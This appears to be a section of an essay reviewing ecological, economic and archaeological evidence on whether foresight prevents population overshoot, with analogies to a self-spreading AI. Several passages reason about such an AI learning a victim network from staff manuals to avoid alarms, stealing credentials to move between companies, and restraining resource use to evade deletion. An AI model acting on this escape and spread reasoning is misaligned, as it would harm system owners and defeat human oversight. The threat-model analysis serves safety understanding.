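Many animals fall between blind adaptation and planning, so they offer a partial test of whether thinking protects a population. Daniel Sol and co-authors reported in 2005 that birds with large brains for their body size establish themselves more often when people introduce them to new places. Researchers have found a similar tendency in other introduced vertebrates. These findings are about establishment, though, and a species that establishes itself easily may still collapse later.

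Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, tested whether species with larger brains for their body size have steadier populations. They used data on 126 species of North American land birds from a survey in which volunteers count birds along set roadside routes every year. For each species, they estimated how much its numbers varied from year to year, after allowing for long-term trends and differences between observers.

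On its own, it did not. The estimated effect was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.05. Brain size mattered only in combination with how variable a species' surroundings were, where the coefficient was 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02. If V is the study's score for variability, the estimated effect of brain size on steadiness is therefore

−0.01 + 0.08 × V.

The link between brain size and steady numbers was close to zero in the mildest places and grew as conditions became less predictable. Small-brained species had less steady numbers in variable places, while large-brained species stayed about as steady everywhere. The full statistical model, which also included migration and lifespan, explained about 22% of the differences in steadiness between species.

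We can learn little about overshoot from these results, because overshoot depends on how a population responds to its own crowding. Fristoe and colleagues could allow for crowding in only 27 species, the ones whose numbers showed no long-term trend. The combined effect of brain size and variability was weaker in this analysis, and it fell just short of statistical significance when they averaged over 1,000 possible family trees of birds.

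A separate analysis of 1,288 non-migratory species from around the world gives more support to the idea that thinking helps an invader. Lineages that already had larger brains were more likely to move into variable habitats, but those already living in variable habitats were generally no more likely to evolve larger brains.

All of this is evidence of flexibility, which is different from foresight. A bird that finds its usual food gone and tries another is responding to a shortage that has already begun. Yearly counts would not show the difference between that bird and one that saw the shortage coming. Fristoe and colleagues call brain size an indirect measure of thinking ability, and the research they cite links it mainly to inventing new behaviour. The hardships they studied were variations in temperature, rainfall and plant growth. These recur in some form, so blind adaptation could also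 have prepared the birds for them.

Fristoe and Botero later found that some small-brained birds also persist in harsh places, by having large guts (WashU, *Big brains or big guts*, 2019). They can live on fibrous food that remains available in winter, and they raise many young, so their numbers recover after a bad year. Birds have trouble combining large guts with large brains, because both use a lot of energy and large-brained species tend to raise fewer young. A similar trade-off applies to software, because a more capable model usually needs more computing power, so fewer copies fit on the same machines.

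### Explorers who starved where others lived

The most serious objection is to the premise that humans owe their spread to foresight. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one unfamiliar habitat. On their account, people succeed because they copy others accurately, and know-how builds up over generations beyond what any one person could invent or even understand.

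Their main example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with a picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd, in *Culture*, puts the number of men at 129. The name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and the Central Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years.

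Franklin's men lacked detailed local know-how. Inuit hunters waited at seals' breathing holes, on ice with enough snow to muffle their footsteps, and laid a piece of down over each hole so that it moved when a seal came up. They made their clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Franklin's men had about two years to work out such things and did not. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen began a two-winter stay on the same island. He sought out the local Netsilik people, learned from them how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and handle sled dogs, and brought his crew through alive.

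The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin's men, because Central Inuit groups were small and feeding 129 people from one stretch of coast would have been hard even for skilled hunters. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer example. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. People remembered that the tools existed and would have benefited from them, but nobody could work out how to make them, and the population fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

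Boyd and colleagues also reject the idea that copying helps simply because it is easier than finding things out. Suppose a few people in a group copy others instead of learning for themselves. They get the same knowledge with less effort, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their information traces back to someone who learned it first-hand longer ago. If conditions have changed since then, the information is outdated. Copying spreads until it is no better than learning alone, and the group is then no better off than if nobody had copied.

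Copying improves a group's prospects only if it also helps the group create useful knowledge. It can do so when people copy if a problem is hard and learn for themselves if it is easy, improve slightly on what they inherit, or copy whoever is most successful. Copying the most successful people takes no more understanding than following the manioc recipe. In Fiji, it maintains food taboos that keep pregnant women from eating fish that may be poisonous.

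#### What the defenders of foresight can reply

Amundsen's success depended on local know-how, but he used foresight in seeking it out in advance. And the first people to enter an empty continent had no locals to teach them. Boyd and colleagues can answer that such expansions were slow enough for generations of small improvements. By their dates, people reached the latitude of Moscow about 40,000 years ago and took another 10,000 years to reach the Arctic Ocean.

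The cognitive niche and cultural niche accounts are closer than their names suggest. Pinker writes that the armadillo hunters inherited some of their skill and improvised the rest. Richerson and Boyd, in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, give individual intelligence a key role, because many people of modest ability can outdo any genius by improving on one another's ideas for generations. The 2026 review *Through Time and Across Traits* treats the cultural niche as one of several hypotheses about human evolution.

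Boyd and colleagues describe a case that involved both processes. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters could not fire them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course as soon as they stopped paddling. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried to fix this with a wooden plate at the stern, copied from the rudders of European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters imitated him, made worse versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. That position happened to work, and 50 years of small changes produced the modern kayak keel.

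Both accounts cast doubt on the optimistic inference. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that culture produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution does. Humans could therefore have improved their hunting faster than their prey could adapt, through accumulated trial and error and with little foresight. Even then, the record of species that adapt only through genetic evolution would be a poor guide to an invader that learns and shares what it learns.

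### What an AI would inherit

If the cognitive niche explains human success, the danger from an AI system depends mainly on how well it reasons, and one very capable copy might work out how to survive in a network it had never seen. If the cultural niche explains that success instead, the danger depends more on how much know-how the system starts with and how well its copies share what they learn.

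Grace takes the second view of human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from trading with them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So she doubts that one system somewhat smarter than a person could soon outdo a whole society.

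But an AI trained on human writing starts out much closer to Bob than to Alice. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would extract more from humanity's stock of knowledge than people do, and would coordinate better, but she notes that some knowledge exists only in habits, personal contact and physical things such as factories. Much of a person's power comes from rights, money and relationships, which people could withhold from an AI, though a system spreading without permission could steal some of these.

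The Polar Inuit lost their boats because the people who knew how to build them died. If an AI stored its lessons in files that every copy could read, defenders would have to destroy or corrupt all the files to erase the knowledge. But defenders who found the shared files could study them or plant false lessons, which could spread between copies much as tawny crazy ants, by feeding one another, spread the parasite that destroyed them.

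Lessons can also become outdated. Once defenders changed their systems, copies that relied on old lessons would fail together, as imitators do in the model that Boyd and colleagues describe. Copies working to a common plan could avoid this by assigning some copies to explore, but competing copies would each be tempted to leave the risk of exploring to others.

How much an AI would gain from sharing may depend on how capable it already is. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, a 2026 study, found that social learning emerges reliably only among learners of moderate capacity. Weak learners' signals are too unreliable to be worth following, and strong learners mostly don't need them. This suggests that sharing would matter most for moderately capable agents. A population of very capable agents would be more like the invader that Pinker's theory suggests,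 with each able to work things out for itself.

An AI entering an unfamiliar company network might know a great deal about networks in general but little about this one, much as Franklin's officers took a library to the Arctic but did not know how to hunt seals. Working out the details by trial and error could set off alarms. Amundsen learned from the people who lived in the Arctic, and an intruder that could read the staff's manuals and messages could learn from the staff in the same way.

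## What population models say foresight can and cannot prevent

An invader can know how to feed itself in an unfamiliar place and still overshoot and crash later. It is hard to tell from history whether foresight would prevent this, because societies that planned well usually differed from the others in many other ways. In a mathematical model, a researcher can give a population foresight and change nothing else.

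### Making up for a delay

A population can overshoot simply because it reacts late. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed an equation for this, now known as the delayed logistic:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N(t−τ)/K).

N is the number of animals, r is their growth rate when they have plenty of room, and K is the number at which births and deaths balance. A population that responded to its present size would rise smoothly to K and stay there. But here growth depends on N(t−τ), the population's size τ years ago, so the population responds to crowding that may no longer exist.

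Suppose a population grows about 65% a year when the land is empty (r = 0.5 a year) and the carrying capacity K is 1,000. A decision to breed takes four years to add an adult (τ = 4), and breeders consider only how crowded the land is when they decide. After the population passes 1,000, it keeps growing for another four years because the new adults come from decisions made when there was still room. It climbs to about 2,900, collapses to about 70, and repeats the cycle every 17 or 18 years.

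Whether the cycles last depends on r multiplied by τ. Close to K, the difference n between N and K approximately follows

dn/dt = −r × n(t−τ).

A swing of constant size, n = cos(ωt), satisfies this only if ωτ = π/2 and ω = r, so rτ = π/2, or about 1.57. At that value the response comes a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes the population down hardest just as it falls past K. If rτ is smaller, each swing is smaller than the last. If rτ is larger, as in the example, where it is 2, small swings grow into a lasting cycle.

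If the breeders forecast crowding three years ahead and base their decisions on it, births lag behind crowding by only one year, since the decisions still take four years to have an effect. This cuts rτ to 0.5. Starting from a few animals, the population now overshoots 1,000 by less than 1% and then settles. Forecasting one year ahead would also end the cycles eventually, since rτ would be 1.5, but each swing would be only about an eighth smaller than the one before.

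If a fixed share of the population forecast three years ahead and the rest did not, a share of about 18% would be enough to make the cycles die out. The forecasters slow down earlier in a boom but start breeding again sooner after a crash, and over a full cycle they grow as much as everyone else.

The assumptions behind these results are about as favourable to foresight as a model's can be. Forecasting is easy because everyone who will join the population in the next three years comes from breeding decisions already made. K also never changes, so the food supply recovers fully once numbers fall, however far the population overshoots. In reality, many invaders damage what they live on.

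### A forest that people can use up

In a model with a resource that can run down, Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, tried to explain the history of a small Polynesian island more than 3,000 km from Chile. Archaeologists now disagree about whether its population really collapsed before Europeans came, but the model is useful whatever they conclude. It has two equations:

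dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS).

S is the stock of forest and soil, and L is the number of people. In the first equation, regrowth adds to the stock and harvest reduces it. In the second, the population grows faster when each person harvests more. Here r and K describe the forest, whereas in the delayed logistic they described the population. Time is measured in decades.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
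|---|---|---|
| K | Largest stock the island can carry | 12,000 |
| r | Regrowth when the stock is small | 4% a decade |
| α | Harvest per worker for each unit of stock | 0.00001 |
| β | Share of labour that goes into harvesting | 0.4 |
| φ | Effect of food on population growth | 4 |
| b − d | Population growth with no harvest | −10% a decade |

With the forest untouched, the population grows at −0.1 + (4 × 0.00001 × 0.4 × 12,000) = 0.092, or about 9% a decade. Growth stops when the forest stock has fallen to 6,250, roughly half its original size. A population that starts with forty settlers reaches that point after about 900 years, when it numbers about 10,000.

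When the population peaks, the forest and soil regrow by about 120 units a decade while the people take 250. The stock therefore keeps falling for about another 250 years. The population falls with it, to about 3,800 by 1722, when the first Dutch ships arrived. It drops below the model's steady state of about 4,800 people, then approaches that number in ever smaller swings.

Raising the regrowth rate r from 0.04 to 0.35 almost removes the bust. The population then peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a fall of less than 1%. Brander and Taylor use this to explain why other Polynesian islands fared better. Easter Island's palm needed 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, against seven to ten for the coconut and fan palms that grew elsewhere. People are equally short-sighted in both versions, so a population can avoid a crash without planning well. In the model, settlers die out whatever the regrowth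 rate if the largest stock their island can carry is below 6,250. Polynesians once lived on a dozen islands that were empty when Europeans found them, and all but one of these were relatively small.

#### Ingenuity without foresight

The islanders in this model put 40% of their labour into harvesting even when they are starving. *Some Further Economics of Easter Island* (Pezzey and Anderies, 2000) adds a minimum amount of food that everyone tries to get first. As the forest shrinks, people move labour from other work, such as carving statues, into harvesting. Once the forest stock falls below 1,500, they only harvest.

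The bust is worse when hungry people work harder to feed themselves. The population keeps growing until the stock is down to 4,000 instead of 6,250. It peaks at about 16,000 instead of 10,000, and the fall afterwards is much more severe. Each person responds reasonably to a shortage that has already begun, with the kind of flexibility large-brained birds show, but together they strip the forest faster.

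Nagase (2011), in *Evolution of population-resource dynamics models*, compared the many models descended from the Easter Island model and found that better harvesting tends to make busts worse, while faster resource growth tends to help. In one version, inventions that improved both together still made the cycle more violent, which Nagase finds puzzling.

Overshoot also does more damage where the resource has a tipping point beyond which it cannot recover. Taylor's *Environmental crises past present and future* adds one to the Easter Island model. From some starting conditions the island still reaches a steady state, but from others the resource and the people both disappear. A population that learns only from its own crashes might learn a great deal from a crash that ends in a steady state, but it would not survive one that destroys the resource.

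### A planner with perfect foresight

Brander and Taylor suspect that many of the islanders in their model never noticed the problem, because the forest shrank by no more than 5% over a typical adult life of about 30 years. Later work cited by Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, suggests that about 40% of islanders lived to between 40 and 55. Even if the islanders had predicted the decline, that might not have saved them, because almost nobody who planted a palm would have lived to eat its fruit.

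In *The fate of Easter Island* (2006), the economists David Good and Rafael Reuveny model islanders who manage the forest as well as possible, as if a single planner with an endless time horizon were choosing for them. Merico reports that the population still goes through a boom and bust much like the one Brander and Taylor found.

In *On the Collapse of Historical Civilizations*, Good and Reuveny (2009) extended earlier work to four historical societies, trying different ways of adding up people's welfare. They concluded that the collapses "may have been socially optimal", whereas the usual explanations are ignorance, short-sightedness and poor institutions. On this view, a society could see its decline coming centuries ahead, have full power to prevent it, and reasonably let it happen.

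#### What makes the bust worth having

The result depends partly on how much the planner cares about the distant future. Economists express this as a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. The peak comes about 900 years after settlement. At a discount rate of 1%, a loss that far away counts for about one part in 7,700 of the same loss today. At 0.1%, it counts for about two-fifths.

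Reuveny's lecture summary *Historical Social Collapse* describes simulations in which people have infinite foresight and can improve their technology instantly and without limit. Society still collapses in almost all cases unless the discount rate is very low by present-day standards. At higher rates, the planner foresees the collapse but usually gives the future too little weight to prevent it.

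The planner also has little control over the size of the population. Good and Reuveny kept the equation in which births rise with food, as Nagase points out, so the planner can slow population growth only by giving people less to eat. Real societies have had other ways to limit population. In *Resource Use, Institutions, and Sustainability* (2000), Jon Erickson and John Gowdy compare Easter Island with Tikopia, another Pacific island, where customs that kept the population steady allowed people to use the land without running it down.

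Slow regrowth also matters. The settlers found a forest that had stood for about 37,000 years, with far more trees than they could keep replacing. Even a careful planner might want to use up some of that forest, which would support more people for a while than the island could feed permanently.

An example shows why that might look like a good thing. Suppose one island has 10,000 people for 200 years and then 5,000 for the next 800, while another has 5,000 throughout. Over the thousand years, the first island has six million person-years and the second has five million. A planner who added up the welfare of everyone who ever lived could prefer the first, provided the crash did not cause too much misery, while one who cared about the average life, or the worst one, might well choose the second.

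Pezzey and Anderies came closer to preventing the bust in a model whose people do not look ahead at all. The model taxes harvests and returns the revenue in equal shares, which makes harvesting less attractive without reducing anyone's overall income. Suitable tax rates, varied over the centuries, almost eliminate the overshoot. In a society without money, the equivalent would be a taboo or social pressure against taking too much, though they do not explain how such a custom would arise or who would enforce it.

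This does not contradict Good and Reuveny, because Pezzey and Anderies looked for a tax that would avoid overshoot, while Good and Reuveny's planner seeks the greatest total benefit, with later benefits counting for less.

Good and Reuveny found that their assumptions affect the path a society takes more than the state it ends up in, and a boom and bust is part of the path. Merico adds that a planner model leaves out the differences between people, and that none of the Easter Island studies he reviewed had defined "collapse" in a way that others could apply. In a later model of the island, he and a colleague could produce a sudden collapse, a slow decline, or a healthy society brought down by European diseases by adjusting seven parameters within fairly small ranges. Models this adaptable can show that a bust is possible despite foresight, but they are little use for estimating how often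 foresight would prevent one.

### When extinction pays

In *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark studied a starker version of the planner's choice. He asked when the sole owner of an animal population would deliberately wipe it out. A sole owner has no rivals, so competition cannot explain overuse.

Suppose whales increase by at most 5% a year and money in the bank earns 10%. An owner who leaves 100 whales in the sea has at most 105 next year, while one who sells them and banks the proceeds has money worth 110. If the last whale is also worth more than it costs to catch, the most profitable plan is to kill them all. In general, killing every animal can be the most profitable plan when the discount rate, here 10%, exceeds the fastest rate at which the animals can multiply.

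In Brander and Taylor's model, Easter Island's forest and soil regrow by at most 4% a decade, or about 0.4% a year, which is lower than almost any ordinary discount rate. A planner with accurate forecasts might therefore still not save much. The comparison is loose, because harvesting gets harder as the forest thins, and an owner would normally stop before the last tree.

Unlike Clark's owner, an invader may have nowhere to bank the proceeds, and if it destroys the only thing it lives on, it dies too. Destruction is the better choice when the invader has somewhere else to go. A fishing fleet can move to another species, and a self-spreading AI that had used up the credentials it stole from one company might use what it had gained to enter another. Such an invader could foresee a local bust and accept it as part of moving on.

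Whether an invader holds back would also depend on its goals. An AI system trying to finish a task by Friday has no reason to avoid being discovered a month later. An invader with a very long horizon would have more reason to hold back, but it would also be the kind of system Yampolskiy worries about, one that patiently gathers power for decades before it acts. The foresight that makes a bust less likely could therefore make an invader more dangerous.

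### When only some members look ahead

Most populations have no planner who decides for everybody. At the population peak in Brander and Taylor's model, 10,000 people harvest 250 units a decade from a forest stock of 6,250. One person who foresaw the crash and stopped harvesting would save 0.025 units a decade, which would hardly change the forest, and would starve.

In the delayed logistic model, a minority of forecasters could steady the whole population because they gave up nothing by forecasting. But people who limit their use of a shared forest do give something up, and most of the benefit goes to others, including those who don't limit their use.

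*Civilization and the evolution of short sighted agents* (Basuchoudhary, Allen and Siemers, 2008), a preliminary paper from the Virginia Military Institute, explores what happens when foresighted and short-sighted people live together. It starts from the stag hunt, a game based on a passage by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run after a passing hare. In the model, foresighted people always wait for the stag, and short-sighted people always go for the hare.

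In one population model, people meet at random in pairs. Two foresighted people get 3 each, and two short-sighted people get 1 each. When the types meet, the short-sighted person gets 2 and the foresighted one gets 0. The game continues for another round with probability p, and the short-sighted type discounts later rounds more heavily. Whichever type does better on average becomes more common.

If x is the share of foresighted people, they take over when x is above

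x* = 1 / (3(1 − δH)/(1 − δS) − 1),

and die out when it is below. Here δS and δH are the weights that foresighted and short-sighted people put on the next round, each equal to p divided by one plus that type's discount rate.

Suppose the foresighted don't discount future rewards at all and the short-sighted discount them by 10% a round. With a 95% chance of another round, the foresighted need to make up about 14% of the population to win. With an 80% chance, they need about 32%. Danger therefore makes it harder for the foresighted to win, because they are less likely to survive to collect the rewards they plan for. An invader under heavy attack might likewise find it harder to keep its members to a common policy of restraint.

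A weakness of the model is that it measures each type's success by how much that type values its own future, so patient people do better partly because they value their future more. Natural selection would depend on the food they actually get. If both types used the same discount rate, the threshold would be one half. In either case, the outcome depends on how many planners there are at the start, however accurate their predictions.

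Real communities sometimes protect a shared resource. Brander and Taylor draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and water. A shared and correct understanding of the problem helps most. It also helps if the group is small and its members trust each other, and if a new rule affects everyone in much the same way and is easy to enforce. Ostrom found that some groups succeed in these conditions and others go on destroying the resource they depend on.

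Copies of one AI system might meet several of these conditions more easily than people do. They could share the same goals and the same understanding of the problem, and a common plan might make them act almost like a single planner. But copies that had changed since they separated, or that worked for different users, would be in the islanders' position, each with reason to use a stolen machine fully before another copy did.

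### Restraint without planning

Some species may avoid overusing their food even without foresight. Ecologists call a predator or grazer prudent if it eats enough to keep its population going but not so much that the population destroys its food supply. The idea fell out of favour in the 1970s because critics thought such restraint could evolve only if selection acted on whole groups, which they considered unlikely. They reasoned that if one predator holds back, a neighbour that eats more will take the prey and leave more offspring.

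*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (2022), by Orestes Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Axel Rossberg, answers this objection with a model of many separate habitat patches. They simulate one patch in detail, starting with 20 prey species and 10 consumer species, and new species keep arriving from elsewhere. Each new consumer species inherits its aggressiveness from an existing one, with a random change that lowers it more often than it raises it.

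A consumer that attacks too weakly can't feed itself and disappears. One that attacks too strongly eliminates its best prey and has to live on what is left. It may survive like this for a long time, but a small change such as a disease can then wipe it out. Consumers that attack moderately last longer, which gives them more time to send colonists to other patches. Over many generations, aggression settles at a moderate level. Earlier models with a single prey species also produced restraint, but only along with violent local booms and busts that ecologists rarely see in nature.

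Restraint of this kind comes from blind adaptation. It evolves because greedy populations die out and restrained ones from other patches replace them, so some populations still collapse. It is also suited to the conditions in which it evolved. A level of aggression that was moderate at home may be ruinous among prey that have never met the newcomer, which would help explain why invading predators so often eat too much. This process also needs many patches, because a population that occupied the only one, as humans do on Earth, would have no restrained neighbours to replace it.

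A self-spreading AI might be in the opposite situation, because computer networks are numerous and partly separate. If some copies used so much computing power that the computers' owners noticed and deleted them, the copies that used less would remain and spread. The population could become more restrained over time even if no copy planned to be. An observer could easily mistake this restraint for foresight.

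### How far the results carry over to enemies

Prediction, motive and coordination are separate conditions, and an invader can have any of them without the others. Good and Reuveny's planner can predict and coordinate but has little reason to prevent the bust. A lone islander who sees the bust coming has reason to prevent it but can't do so alone. Tikopia's customs could have worked even if few of the people who followed them could have explained their purpose. Anyone who argues that an AI would escape a bust because it can predict one is therefore assuming that it would also have the motive and the coordination to prevent it.

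Another gap between these models and the optimistic inference mostly concerns enemies. A forest regrows by the same rule every decade, whatever anyone plans, which makes perfect foresight conceivable. Where the models include a check like an enemy, it is simple. In one family of models that Nagase describes, people begin to fight when the resource per person falls below a certain level, and the fighting raises the death rate. If the fighting starts early enough, it steadies the population by slowing growth before the resource is gone.

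The delayed logistic can also model a population's contest with its enemies, if τ is the time they take to respond. Suppose copies of a program double every day and defenders respond to the number of copies a week earlier. K is then the number at which deletions would balance new copies. After passing K, the population could keep growing for seven more days and reach as much as 2^7 = 128 times K. If the defenders were only a day behind, it could at most double. The slowest enemies produce the largest busts, but only after the largest booms, and the population may do a great deal of harm before it collapses.

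In this version, an invader that foresaw the response would slow down voluntarily, and both boom and bust would shrink. But in the equation, defenders always respond the same way to a given number of copies. Real defenders can change their methods, and a fungus or an insect can change too, by evolving. The games people play against evolving pests are a better guide to opponents that adapt than any model of a forest.

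## Whether humans settling new continents avoided collapse

Humans could plan, and on the optimistic account they settled new continents without collapsing. The species can keep growing while a village or a whole region loses nearly everyone, so this account can be true at one scale and false at another. Few early settlers recorded their numbers, so archaeologists estimate them from what the settlers left behind.

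### Counting people from charcoal and bones

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. Half of what remains decays about every 5,700 years, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a charred seed or a bone from the amount left. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, so researchers convert each reading into calendar years with a calibration curve, based largely on tree rings and other material of known age. Each sample gets a range of possible dates, some more likely than others.

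Archaeologists track a region's population over time by collecting its radiocarbon dates and adding the date ranges together. Peaks in the summed curve should mark times when many people were lighting fires and leaving rubbish. Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, traces the idea to John Rick, who argued in 1987 that, other things being equal, "more occupation produced more carbon dates".

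The number of radiocarbon dates from a period often depends on more than its population. Archaeologists want to know when people first reached a place, so they may date the earliest layers more often than later ones. The summed curve would then show a boom at first arrival and a bust soon afterwards, even if the population had held steady. Older material has also had longer to rot or wash away, which makes early populations look too small. Calibration also creates false peaks and troughs that extra samples cannot remove, because dates bunch together where the calibration curve is steep and spread out where it is flat.

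A change in how people live can also look like a population crash. Hunter-gatherer sites in South America held about 25 to 30 people each, while later villages in the region often held 200. If 3,000 people left 100 camps of 30 and settled in 15 villages of 200, the number of sites would fall by 85% while the population stayed the same.

Adding the ranges together also hides how uncertain the total is. In Crema's example, ten dates certainly belong to one period, while 100 dates each have a 10% chance of belonging to another. The probabilities sum to ten in both periods, so the curve looks flat. But the second period has only a 13% chance of containing exactly ten dates, with a 41% chance of containing more and a 45% chance of containing fewer.

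Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, advise archaeologists to stop using summed radiocarbon curves. The method assumes that all the samples come from one changing population, yet it converts each sample to calendar years independently. They also distrust the usual way of testing a curve against simulated populations. Their replacement estimates how often dateable samples occurred over time and when that rate changed abruptly. Most of the population studies below rely on summed curves, so the busts they report are more credible where evidence from settlements, pollen or DNA also indicates a decline.

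### Hunters in South America

South America is a good place to look for a human boom and bust, because people reached it late and spread across it quickly, and few others arrived later to confuse the record. Goldberg, Mychajliw and Hadly (2016), in *Post-invasion demography of prehistoric humans in South America*, collected 5,464 radiocarbon dates from 1,147 sites. The summed curve of these dates climbs steeply from about 13,000 years ago, peaks around 11,000 years ago and drops abruptly. From 9,000 to 5,500 years ago it fluctuates around a constant level, and then it rises again.

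News reports presented this as a collapse. According to Stanford News' *Populations of early human settlers grew like an 'invasive species'*, the settlers' numbers crashed after they overconsumed local resources. VOA's *Researchers* (2016), a Reuters story, put the population at about 300,000 in the first phase and about a million by the end of the second.

Goldberg and colleagues are more cautious about the crash. In the model that fitted their data best, the population doubles about every 530 years at first, then levels off without crashing. They call it "tempting" to see the drop after the first peak as overshoot, perhaps because the large animals that people hunted were dying out. They did find evidence of later ups and downs. They simulated 200 steady populations with as many dates as they had for 9,000 to 5,500 years ago, and the real curve varied 2.3 times as much as the simulated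 ones did on average.

The population figures are also less certain than they look. The model estimates only how much the founding population grew, which is 274-fold by about 9,000 years ago and 616-fold by 2,000 years ago. Assuming 1,000 founders gives populations of 274,000 and then 616,000, but 300 founders would give about 82,000 and then 185,000. The figure of a million comes from a different calculation, which compares the density of dates near the beginning and end of the record.

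Later studies disagree about the timing and size of any early bust. Prates, Politis and Perez (2020), in *Rapid radiation of humans in South America after the last glacial maximum*, used only dates that met strict standards and also found that growth that levels off fits better than unlimited growth. Their curve has several spikes, the earliest around 12,500 years ago. They think these could be overshoots, or could result from archaeologists dating too many samples from old sites in Patagonia. Prates and Perez (2021), in *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, found that the curve declined slightly from about 12,500 to 11,600 years ago, then rose again.

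Prates and Perez argue that hunting was the main reason South America's large animals disappeared. A type of stone spear point suited to big game appeared about 13,000 years ago, and within a century or so the number of dated remains of large animals began to fall. The continent lost 82% of its large mammal species. If hunters caused this, their ability to reason made them better at killing but did not lead them to restrain themselves. Like the lone islander in the Easter Island model, each band had little reason to hold back, because an animal it spared would probably feed somebody else.

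The long plateau may hide real declines. Riris and Arroyo-Kalin (2019), in *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change*, found three downturns between about 8,600 and 6,000 years ago, separated by recoveries of two centuries or less. They think these were much more than fluctuations around a stable level. The first began just as rainfall was becoming much more erratic. In the far south, where rainfall varied least, the population largely escaped the decline. This evidence is correlational, but the regional difference is what we would expect if climate caused the declines.

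People in South America began domesticating plants around 9,000 years ago, but Goldberg and colleagues found little extra population growth until most people lived in settled farming communities, between 5,500 and 3,500 years ago. Even after growth resumed, the population doubled only about every 3,000 years. Perez et al. (2017) replied in *Domestication and Human Demographic History in South America* that little was known about the effect of the first crops. The underlying data are also patchy. *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates* (2022) describes many of the South American collections it draws on as incomplete and largely outdated.

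### Farmers in Europe

Farmers have to plan ahead because they save seed through the winter and clear land months before it feeds them. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* quotes the ecological anthropologist Sean Downey on the common assumption that technology "buffers out those instabilities" in human populations. In 2013, Downey and others, led by the archaeologist Stephen Shennan, tested whether technology had done this in 12 regions of western Europe.

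In 10 of the 12 regions, the summed curve rose significantly when farming arrived and later fell back to its long-term trend. In Scotland and Ireland it fell well below the trend. Some of the declines were 30 to 60%, as large as historians' estimates for the Black Death. Most regions had more than one boom and bust, which makes it less likely that archaeologists created the pattern by concentrating on the first farmers.

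Evidence other than radiocarbon dates partly supports the boom-bust pattern. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes settlements that grew in number and size over several generations and then shrank or emptied. In cemeteries, a high share of young people among the dead can indicate a high birth rate. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) used this measure to check the radiocarbon record and found a dip about 1,200 years after farming arrived, though it was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) estimates that population density in Central Europe and southern Scandinavia rose without a steep fall afterwards.

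Researchers also disagree about what caused the European busts. Shennan's team found no consistent link with climate. They suggested exhausted soil, erosion or dependence on a few crops and animals, but stressed that this was speculation. By contrast, *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) links booms and busts across Europe to changes in solar activity and climate. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* suggests war as a third possible cause. In its simulations, violent conflict that grew more common as regions filled up produced busts like the real ones, but changes in climate did not.

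### How deep downturns went, and who recovered

A comparison across the world suggests that the typical downturn was fairly shallow. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, reanalysed radiocarbon dates from 16 regions and found 154 downturns over 30,000 years. They scored how well a population withstood each one. If activity falls by a fraction f, the score works out as

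(1 − f) / (1 + f),

which is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if activity stops. The median score for downturns that they attributed to the environment was 0.65, which corresponds to a fall of about 21%. Many busts in introduced species are far deeper, and some exceed 98%. But in about a third of the human cases, activity fell by more than half.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 86% of downturns ended with activity still below its starting level. About two in five populations got back to at least 90% of that level by the end. Some downturns were not declines, because Riris and colleagues counted any period when activity fell significantly short of steady growth. In the Caribbean, Korea and the Central Plains of China, about two-fifths of downturns ended with activity higher than when they began.

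Researchers could find no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns. They attributed 48 to the environment, most often drought, and 33 to a mixture of environmental and cultural changes. Farmers and herders had downturns significantly more often than people who foraged at sea or combined several ways of getting food. Producing food may have allowed larger populations but exposed them to failures that foragers avoided.

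Populations that had downturns more often also withstood them better and recovered faster. Riris and colleagues suggest that people learned from bad times and passed on what worked. That would be learning from past harm rather than foresight. Part of the link may come from how they measured frequency. They divided the number of downturns a region had had by the length of the current one, so shorter downturns scored as more frequent. If short downturns also tended to be shallow, populations with frequent downturns would seem to withstand them better even if nobody had learned anything.

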